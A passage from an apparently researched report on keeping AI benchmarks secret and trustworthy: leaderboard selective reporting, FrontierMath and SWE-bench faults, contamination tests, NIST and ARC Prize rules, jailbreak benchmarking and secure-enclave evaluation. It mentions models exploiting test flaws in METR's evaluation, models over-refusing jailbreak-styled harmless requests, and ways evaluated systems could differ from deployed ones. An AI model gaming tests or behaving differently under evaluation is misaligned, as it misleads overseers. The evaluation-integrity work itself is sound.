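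The organisation that runs the Arena disputed the conclusions. It said that it invited all developers to submit models for testing, and that those who submitted fewer models than others were not treated unfairly. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models, which the public cannot try.

The first point is a good answer only if every developer knew about private testing, and Singh and colleagues say they learned of it in conversation with the organisers. The second is reasonable but does not solve the selection problem. The Arena could publish the number of versions each company had tried without showing their scores, or discard the private votes and restart the count at release. Singh and colleagues would prefer the Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

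Truong and colleagues conclude instead that evaluators should keep the scoring formula and reporting rules private, as well as the prompts. This would make it harder to tune a model to the formula, but a company could still pick its best result, because it needs only the scores to do so. Secrecy made the problem of selective reporting worse, because readers of the leaderboard did not know how many attempts each entry was chosen from.

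### FrontierMath: a hidden test with a paying customer

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch released it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private to prevent leaks. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems then complained that nobody had told them about OpenAI's involvement.

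In January 2025, Epoch said that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch later added that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, but would not receive the solutions to a 50-problem holdout Epoch was preparing.

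The benchmark was hidden from the public and from rival developers, but OpenAI, whose result attracted the most attention, had access to it. In December outsiders did not know about this access, and they had no way to verify OpenAI's verbal promise. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The holdout helps, but it is small. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has. Its score on the 50 held-out problems would have to be about 13 points lower to show that the first score is inflated, since a smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The holdout could therefore expose large-scale memorisation but not a modest advantage. OpenAI would also receive the held-out questions, so its staff could in principle work out the answers or collect similar problems for training.

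When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10% of the problems, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test the previous December. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, used more computing power, and used a different selection of problems, which may explain the gap.

In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of the benchmark, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. An error does not always make the official answer wrong, so 42% is not an estimate of how many correct answers the old version had rejected. It is still very high for a test that experts had written and reviewed, and that people had cited for a year and a half.

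The mistakes went unnoticed partly because the problems were secret, so thousands of mathematicians who might have caught them never saw the problems. Errors in a hard test are also difficult to notice while models are weak. A model that solves 2% of the problems will fail most of the faulty ones whether or not the official answer is right. Once models solve most of the sound problems, the faulty ones are easier to find, because several strong models may agree on an answer that differs from the official one.

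The evaluator can check for errors without publishing the questions. It can ask a few outside experts to solve a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and count how often their answers differ from the key. If a fifth of the problems had serious errors, a sample of 20 would have only about a 1% chance of including none of them.

### SWE-bench Verified: faults in a public test

Faults in public tests can also last a long time. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, and automatic checks test each repair. OpenAI released it in 2024 after paying software developers to remove unsuitable tasks from an earlier version.

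In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the benchmark and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

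The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the other 362 are probably flawed less often. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that repaired everything correctly, without knowing the peculiarities of the checks, could therefore score as low as 84%. A higher score might show that the model had learned those peculiarities.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified lasted about as long as those in FrontierMath, so publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will correct it quickly. But because SWE-bench Verified was public, any outside researcher could read a task, inspect its checks, and compare a model's repair with the published one to look for signs of memorisation. Outsiders could do none of this with FrontierMath and had to wait for Epoch to investigate.

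While studying MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that a popular free program for scoring language models gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%. Because the code and the solutions were public, they could find the mistake and correct it with the program's developers, after which the reference solutions scored 100%. They warn that scores the faulty part of the program produced before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. An evaluator with a hidden test can run the same check by scoring its own answer key, and can publish the scoring program without revealing any questions.

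### Why a gap does not prove cheating

The cases above suggest several reasons why a model might do worse on fresh questions than on public ones. Its developer may have trained on the test, as people often allege, but the new questions may also be harder, as they were in the image-recognition tests that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. The format may be less familiar, or the evaluator may have used a different version of the model, a different temperature or less computing power.

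The way an evaluator selects questions can also create a gap. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark whose organisers kept only questions that certain existing models had failed. Suppose six models are equally good, and each answers a random 20% of questions correctly. If the organisers keep only the questions the first five get wrong, those five score zero on the answers used for the selection, while the sixth scores 20%. A reader might conclude that the sixth model was better, or that its developer had seen the test.

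Some kinds of evidence are more specific. If a model solves a problem but fails when only the wording changes, memorisation is the likely reason. A model that gives the official answer to a question whose official answer is wrong was probably trained on the answer key, especially if the mistake is an odd one. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a statistical test for investigators with access to the model's probabilities. It compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to many random orders. A model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to favour the published order than any other, so the investigator can calculate how often the test would wrongly flag such a model.

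All three methods detect exposure but can't show whether it was intentional, since a crawler may have collected the questions without anyone at the company knowing. The methods can also miss a leak. If a developer shuffled and paraphrased the questions before training, the order test would find little, and a model trained on enough close variants might also pass the rewording test.

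## Rules in use: sealed test sets, internal separation and limited feedback

Because leaks are hard to prove afterwards, some evaluators have rules to prevent them. Under the strictest rules, the test stays on the evaluator's computers. The developer submits its software, and the evaluator runs it on data the developer never sees.

### Face recognition tests at NIST

For many years, NIST has tested face recognition software on images that developers have not seen. It did this in 2006, and a later test, of software that searches for a face in a large collection, used 26.6 million withheld photos.

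Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a developer sends NIST an encrypted, compiled program, which NIST can run without the source code. NIST promises to use the program only for the test and not to give it to anyone else without permission.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that software tested by NIST may not learn from the test photos or contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt to do either, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Developers may submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data. The tests now have new names, but NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page, updated in April 2025, gives the same interval.

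NIST is much more open about what it tests. Grother and colleagues list the types of image, such as visa photos and mugshots, and point developers to public collections of similar ones. The results include error rates for different groups of people and types of image. A developer can therefore learn, for example, that its software does badly on mugshots and collect more of them for training, without seeing any of NIST's.

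The rules also prevent the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. NIST doesn't accept anonymous entries and publishes every result under the submitting organisation's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software.

NIST has to run every submission itself, and its limited computing capacity is the other reason for the four-month interval. This would be harder with leading language models. Their developers would have to hand over closely guarded weights, and the evaluator would need powerful computers to run the models and strong security to prevent theft.

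### ARC-AGI's three sets

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, uses a different level of secrecy for each kind of test.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice, research and demonstrations |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and potentially the companies whose models it tests | Official scores for commercial models |
| Fully private | A small number of trusted parties | Final scores in competitions |

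The competitions resemble NIST's tests. Participants submit programs, and ARC Prize requires them to publish their solutions before they receive their official private scores. The programs run without internet access, which rules out models such as GPT and Claude because they run on their developers' servers. ARC Prize tests those models on the semi-private set and accepts that some tasks may leak. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, each of the two hidden sets has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

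Even a fully private test set can become less reliable with repeated use. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the organisers of the earlier competitions used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave out about 10,000 scores. Participants never saw the tasks, but each task was worth about one percentage point, so a team could change how its program handled one kind of puzzle and see whether its score changed. Under the bound given earlier for models fixed in advance, a score on 100 items has a margin of error of about 14 points for one model and 25 points for 10,000. The margin could be larger here because teams could respond to earlier scores. By comparison, a developer that used every opportunity to submit to NIST would receive 12 results in four years.

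ARC Prize now tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool. Most of the tasks in ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, are private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The new public set also leaves out some of the game mechanics in the private set so that developers can't prepare for all of them (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private sets to look for leaks and overfitting. It verifies an outside submission only if the two scores are within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. A system that solves half of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so an ARC-AGI-2 submission with no leak or overfitting could easily exceed the 3-point limit by chance. A leak could also help a submission pass, because ARC-AGI-1's public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones,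 and a system that had seen the semi-private tasks might get similar scores on both. ARC Prize therefore treats a gap that narrows over time as a warning, although the gap also narrows when systems approach full marks on both sets without a leak.

ARC Prize's policy also limits selective reporting, but less strictly than NIST's. ARC Prize publishes a model's results within 30 days of the model's release. If a company tests several unreleased versions and releases only one, ARC Prize may never publish the others' results. It discourages repeated testing but does not limit how many versions a company can test.

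### Promises not to keep the questions

Under a *zero-data-retention agreement*, a developer promises not to store the prompts an evaluator sends through its API. ARC Prize requires such an agreement from every company whose models it tests, and the AI Security Institute also wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. OpenAI offers outside testers zero retention "where needed", according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

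The evaluator usually can't check whether the developer keeps this promise, and the developer may have good reasons not to make it. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days for its most capable models, which it lists in *Covered Models*. Anthropic does this because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. Automated systems review the stored data for harmful content, and Anthropic may keep it longer during a safety investigation.

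In June 2026, ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified tests on one of these models, Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The conflict is worse for safety tests than for puzzles. An evaluator that sends 500 requests for help with cyberattacks and similar crimes looks like a dangerous user, so the monitoring system may flag the prompts that the evaluator most wants the company not to keep.

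Anthropic has offered some customers a temporary exemption for internal business applications. It also plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The storage option would give an evaluator more control over the stored copies, but Anthropic's automated systems would still process the prompts.

### Canary strings, hashes and new questions

A *canary string* is a long, random piece of text that an evaluator puts in every file of a test. Trainers can search their data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on one of those files.

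Canary strings work only if trainers look for them. They also fail when someone translates a question or copies it to another website without the string. An evaluator could add the string to each prompt sent through an API so that trainers can later find those prompts in their logs, but the string might also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Evaluators can use a *cryptographic hash* to prove they have not altered a hidden test. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its code. The evaluator can publish the hash of the 500 prompts before testing a model and release the prompts years later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm the evaluator did not swap difficult prompts for easy ones.

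Short files need extra protection because outsiders can guess their contents. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only about a million possible versions, and a computer can quickly try them all. The evaluator can prevent this by adding secret random text to the file before calculating the hash. Publishing a separate hash for each prompt would let the evaluator release 100 prompts and prove that they belonged to the original 500. A hash does not show whether the questions are good or have leaked.

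Because no tool prevents every leak, evaluators also have to replace questions. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating hidden questions or generating new ones. They also mention that Scale AI may exclude models from its SEAL leaderboards if the models might have been exposed to the prompts through an API.

If an evaluator replaced a quarter of the 500 prompts each year, it would need 125 new ones, and no prompt would stay in use for more than four years. But if a model's score then rose, the model might be better or the new prompts might be easier. To find out, the evaluator could test an older model on the old and new sets, preferably one it can run on its own computers to keep the new prompts private.

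An evaluator can publish prompts after retiring them so that outsiders can look for mistakes like those Epoch found in FrontierMath. The corrections would come too late for decisions already based on the test, but they would help people judge how much to trust the evaluator's next test.

### Separation inside a developer

A developer that writes its own tests has to keep them from its trainers through internal rules, such as Google's division between development and assurance evaluations. The rules must cover automated processes as well as people. The training data must exclude the model's answers and the graders' comments as well as the questions, because answers and comments often repeat parts of the questions.

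Whoever runs a hidden test also has to decide who may read the model's failures. Trainers who read them can write similar examples for the next training run, even if nobody gives them the test file. A separate evaluation team could read the failures and give trainers a summary. The AI Security Institute uses similar restrictions on its own staff. It divides them into groups with named members and gives each group only the information it needs. It also uses code names for AI companies and for individual tests.

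The institute also requires *preregistration*. Before evaluators get access to a model, they write down the tasks, the scoring method and the form of the report, and have others review them. This makes it harder for evaluators to change the test after seeing how a model performs. The institute still lets them adjust the final prompts during testing, because different models may need different prompts to show what they can do.

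Developers can also withhold information from the software that scores responses during training. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders don't have access to a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good responses. The graders therefore can't directly reward reasoning for looking innocent, and researchers can still use the reasoning as a held-out source of evidence. However, the graders also can't detect cheating that is visible only in the reasoning. The protection is incomplete because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers can change the reasoning too. In the coding experiment described earlier, most detectors became slightly less accurate even without a penalty.

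Outsiders currently have to take a developer's word that it follows such rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. With enough access, these evaluators could search the training data for test questions, count how many versions of a model the company had tested, and check what its graders receive. They could also read every failure and tell the trainers only what kind it was.

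Much would depend on whether embedded evaluators could publish what they found. OpenAI requires its outside testers to sign confidentiality agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts it has released, the results of testing an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. Under the same terms, an embedded evaluator who found test questions in the training data might need the company's permission to tell anyone.

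### What to tell trainers after a failure

An evaluator can give trainers more than a pass/fail result without revealing the whole test. The following table compares four levels of feedback.

| Feedback | What it helps trainers repair | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Nothing specific | At most one bit per test |
| Pass or fail in each category | Weak categories, using examples the trainers write themselves | At most one bit per category, plus the secrecy of the categories |
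| Some examples | The faults in those examples, and perhaps similar ones | The examples, and some of the value of similar questions |
| The full set | Potentially every fault the test found | The whole test |

Suppose a developer tests its model on the 500 hidden prompts after each of ten attempts to fix it. Ten overall verdicts contain at most ten bits, so the margin of error for the final score is about 10 points by the feedback-counting method described earlier. If the evaluator instead gives a verdict for each of 11 categories, the verdicts contain up to 110 bits over the ten rounds, and the margin grows to about 28 points. These are worst cases, but they show why an evaluator might give category results once and only an overall verdict in later rounds.

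The choice of examples to show trainers matters as much as their number. If the model failed 70 of the 500 prompts and the evaluator shows trainers those 70, only the 430 prompts that the model already passed remain hidden. The model would score about 100% on those even if the trainers repaired nothing, so the evaluator would need new prompts to find out whether the repair worked.

Releasing a random 100 prompts, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem. They would include about 14 of the 70 failures, leaving about 56 among the 400 prompts still hidden. If the trainers have fixed the underlying fault, most of those 56 should disappear. But the trainers would have only about 14 failures to learn from instead of 70.

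Giving model trainers feedback by category, without showing them the prompts, keeps every prompt usable for later tests. The industry consortium MLCommons does this in its benchmark for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm, first as written and then with known jailbreak methods applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

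Their rules give different people different information:

- Developers should learn how an attack works in general and which safety property failed, but not the test prompts.
- The public sees an overall grade for each model and how much the attacks weakened it. Results for each kind of harm or attack are available only for all the models combined.
- Authorised auditors and researchers can see the attacks, responses and scoring records under controlled conditions.

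MLCommons also publishes a classification of jailbreaks by how they work. A developer that learns its model is vulnerable to role-play, for instance, can use the classification to write its own role-play attacks for training.

Such training might teach a model to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the original prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that these models were reacting to the style of the attacks. An evaluator could check for this after a repair by also testing the model on harmless requests written in the same style.

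MLCommons withholds detailed results for individual models partly because they are too uncertain. Each kind of harm has only 24 original prompts. At an unsafe response rate of 11%, the standard error on 24 prompts is about 6 percentage points, almost as large as the average effect of the attacks. The software that judges responses also makes more errors than MLCommons wants. A developer told that its model had failed on one kind of harm could therefore end up trying to fix a fault that does not exist.

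Maple and colleagues plan to publish more detail once they can give margins of error, but not in every category. They expect to keep results on indiscriminate weapons combined, because the worst possible misuse would be catastrophic. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for each model, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

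### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues argue that evaluators should generally keep a test's content private and make its design public. One of their examples is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications of what the exam covers and studies of how well its scores predict university grades. Outsiders can use these to judge whether the exam is useful without seeing the next set of questions.

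An AI evaluator could likewise publish sample questions, its rules for writing and grading questions, and evidence that scores predict how models behave in use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. It also recommends that evaluators describe the tasks, the tools available to the model, the computing budget, and their checks for cheating and faulty questions.

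These details can greatly change what a score means. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 as an example. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about six after METR's reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. A reader can understand this difference without seeing the tasks, but only if the evaluator reports both figures and explains the correction.

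Truong and colleagues acknowledge two opposing views. Supporters of full openness say that hiding test content favours people with privileged access and prevents others from finding bias. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Supporters of full secrecy think models can memorise so much that protecting the test matters more than letting others reproduce the results.

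If only a test's design is public, researchers can judge whether the questions are supposed to measure the right thing, but they can't check whether the answer key is wrong on a particular question. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) makes the related objection that outsiders can't reproduce results from private test sets. Giving some independent reviewers access to the questions, as MLCommons does, helps with both problems, but everyone else has to trust the reviewers.

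The case for full secrecy is strongest when developers can learn from the test's design which subjects they can safely neglect, as in the evaluation game. An evaluator could publish the subjects it has already tested and keep future subjects secret.

### Conflicts of interest

People who can't see a test have to trust whoever runs it, and some evaluators also do business with the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale AI evaluates models from OpenAI and Cohere, which are also its customers. A company that sells training data has an incentive to write tests that suit its customers' models. It could also favour them by accident, if the same people write training examples and judge the models' answers.

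To explore this accidental bias, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to represent the staff of two data companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge which copy gave better responses to about 800 new questions.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
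|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% |
| Claude | 39% | 61% |

Each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers more than the other judge did. Bansal and Maini calculate a bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. Without a neutral judge, the experiment can't show which judge was more biased. Language models may also favour familiar writing more than human experts would. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

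They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that no organisation both provide training data and evaluate models. Separation would remove the direct conflict of interest, but evaluators would still need money, and AI companies are an obvious source. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers. It says payment never depends on the results, but testers may still worry about whether they will be invited back.

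ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but says donations don't influence its testing or the verification of scores. It publishes a list of donors, gives them no access to hidden tasks, and bars staff and board members from decisions about companies in which they have a personal interest. A panel of three academics reviews its policy but not every result. These rules make favouritism harder, but outsiders still can't check a score on the hidden tasks for themselves.

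MLCommons lets reviewers examine its hidden material, but Maple and colleagues describe only one review of its attack methods, which a member organisation carried out. A member that develops its own models could benefit from knowing the attacks. A reviewer with no models to sell would be better, if it had the necessary expertise.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations that are reproducible and have both *internal validity* (the results are sound for the conditions tested) and *external validity* (the results also apply outside those conditions).

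Training a model on the test questions would undermine the test's internal validity, so the code gives developers a reason to keep test material out of training. But reproducibility requires that others can repeat the evaluation. A developer using a hidden test could meet both aims by letting independent reviewers rerun it on the sealed questions.

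## Double-blind evaluation inside secure hardware

Running sealed questions on a proprietary model requires the questions and the model's weights to be on the same computer. A developer who controls that computer can read the questions, while an evaluator who controls it can copy the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

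Bucknall and colleagues call this a *mutual privacy problem*, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. An evaluator would learn more about a model if it could see the weights and safeguards. The developer may want to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but watching its work would reveal the prompts. A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets, though the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave uses hardware for much the same purpose.

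### How an enclave works

Suppose the evaluator wants to process the 500 prompts on a rented cloud computer without letting the cloud company read them. Trask and colleagues describe how an enclave makes this possible:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates showing which public keys belong to genuine chips.
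2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer calculates a hash of the next one before starting it. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes, called an *attestation*.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
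5. If everything matches, the evaluator sends the prompts over an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

A hash identifies the running program but does not show what it does. The evaluator can read the program's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can compile the code and compare the hashes itself or rely on someone else to do so, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

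The evaluator still has to trust the manufacturer, because the chip's lowest layers of software are secret. The evaluator also has to choose the rest of the software carefully, because if the enclave allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after it had been checked.

Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support enclaves. It encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor but not its memory or its links to other H100s, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the H100 protects its memory by isolating it from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

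### When both sides have secret code

In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave must protect two customers from each other as well as from the cloud company. Trask and colleagues illustrate the simplest case with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires launch an enclave with a short program that receives both balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each reads the program and checks the attestation before sending a balance.

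This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In AI evaluation, the developer may have trade secrets in the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores answers. But if the evaluator cannot read the developer's code, it cannot tell whether the code will send the prompts back to the developer.

The proposed solution is an *allow-list* of approved functions. Even a secret program consists largely of basic operations that public software libraries provide, such as adding two lists of numbers. The developer can hide the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only functions on the list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

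The allow-list limits where the hidden code can send data, but reveals little about what the code calculates. A dishonest developer could use approved functions to run a different model from the one it claims to be testing.

A dishonest evaluator could also try to leak the model's weights by hiding pieces of them in the test results. Limiting the size of the results makes this much harder. If a test returns 500 answers of 1,000 characters each, it releases about half a megabyte. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes at one byte each, so stealing them this way would take about 16,000 tests.

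### The protocol

OpenMined's software, PySyft, coordinates the exchange as follows:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, either party can upload a mock version of its model or test, with made-up contents in the right format. The other party uses this to write and debug its own code.
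5. Both parties upload their real material and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it. It then sends the results to whichever party they agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

### The pilots

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the test run, which used no secret data. GPT-2, an old open-weight model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five items from a public biology dataset for the institute's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

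The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent most of the rest writing, reviewing and approving code. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The 2026 pilot used a model and test prompts that were actually confidential. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, low-cost model. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested it on prompts from the unused reserve of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. For the AILuminate test, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and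 one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses, rather than receiving only a total score.

Trask and colleagues say the enclave slows computation by less than 5%. They did not measure this themselves but cite a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. The 2024 report gives the same figure and cites a preprint. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU, and from a delay in starting each GPU operation. The slowdown therefore depends on the task, and it could be greater for a model that needs several H100s, because traffic between them has to go through the main processor to be protected.

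Even so, a 5% slowdown would add only half an hour to a ten-hour test. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

The authors do not report any scores from the 2026 tests or say how many prompts the evaluators used. The pilot therefore shows that the organisations could complete the procedure, but not how safe the model is. All 30 authors work for organisations that took part, and half list Google as an affiliation. They acknowledge several weaknesses but do not report any independent attempt to break the system.

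### How the pilot differed from the design

Several of the protections in the design were incomplete in the pilot, as the next table shows.

| Protection in the design | What happened in the 2026 pilot |
|---|---|
| Each party can read the other's code or restrict it to approved functions | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor on the allow-list |
| Anyone can rebuild the software and compare the hashes | The operating system's source code was public, but outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds |
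| Each party verifies the attestation without relying on a central service | Google's services signed and verified the attestation |
| The cloud operator can read the data only by colluding with the chip maker | Google was both the developer and the cloud operator |

The uninspected code matters mainly because it handled the prompts. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public functions would have taken too much work, so Google told AVERI about the problem and AVERI accepted it. The model communicated with other programs through a channel inside the machine, not over a network, which made an accidental leak less likely. But that alone would not stop hidden code from opening another connection, so AVERI had to trust that Google had not written code to do this.

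AVERI may have been right to accept these gaps in a pilot. An evaluator in a regular testing programme might accept similar gaps for the worse reason that it has no other way to get access. Bucknall and colleagues note that outside testing depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part.

### Who can break into the enclave

Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclave systems, including the Intel system used in the pilot. In their attack, TEE.fail, they analysed encrypted traffic recorded by a device placed between the processor and its memory, SecurityWeek reports. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could not read an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory, but the researchers had already shown that this is too optimistic.

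An attacker with the keys that sign attestations can make an ordinary computer look like a secure one. The evaluator would check the signature, find nothing wrong, and send its prompts to a machine the attacker can read. The researchers showed that the stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections.

The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is some reassurance for most cloud customers because few people outside the cloud company can get near the hardware. It is less reassuring when the developer belongs to the same company as the cloud, as Google DeepMind does. Google could carry out such an attack without help from Intel or NVIDIA, although there is no evidence that it tried. Designers of enclave systems often leave physical attacks out of their security claims. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for certifying facts about AI models with Intel and NVIDIA enclaves, explicitly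 excludes them.

The evaluator could reduce this risk by using a cloud that the developer does not own. If the evaluator hosted the enclave, the risk would shift to the developer, because the evaluator would have physical access to a machine holding the developer's weights. A neutral data centre would be better for both, although each would have to trust it not to help the other.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says NVIDIA discloses too little about its GPU protections for researchers to judge easily whether the protections would withstand different attacks. When researchers find a flaw, evaluators can refuse to use the affected version. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves, includes the firmware and basic enclave software in its attestation so that evaluators can do this. But refusing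 a version does not protect prompts that have already leaked through it.

Despite these weaknesses, an enclave protects prompts better than a promise not to keep them. Prompts sent through an ordinary API can leak into training data by accident. Getting them out of a well-built enclave would take a deliberate attack, and an employee who did this would risk a scandal for a few hundred test questions. An enclave therefore protects much better against accidents than against a determined developer. It could also suit ARC Prize, which declined to test Claude Fable 5 because it would have had to let Anthropic store the puzzles.

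### Is it the model that customers use?

An attestation can show which software ran in the enclave, but the developer uploads the weights separately and the evaluator cannot inspect them. The developer could therefore upload an especially cautious version for the test and sell a different one.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars used steering wheel position, speed and other signals to detect official emissions tests, and controlled their emissions properly only during those tests. An AI developer would not need such a detector, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model.

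The enclave could calculate a hash of the weights during the test, and the developer could run its commercial service in enclaves that attest to the same hash. Customers could then check that the weights match the ones tested without seeing them. The hash would not cover any filters or standing instructions in the commercial service, which may also change the model's behaviour. The developer would also need a new test, or at least a new comparison, whenever it updated the weights.

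Without such a system, the evaluator could send 1,000 less valuable prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare refusal rates. If the expected rate were about 86%, a gap of more than about 3 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison could reveal a crude substitution, but not one that affected only rare or specialised requests.

### Leaks outside the enclave

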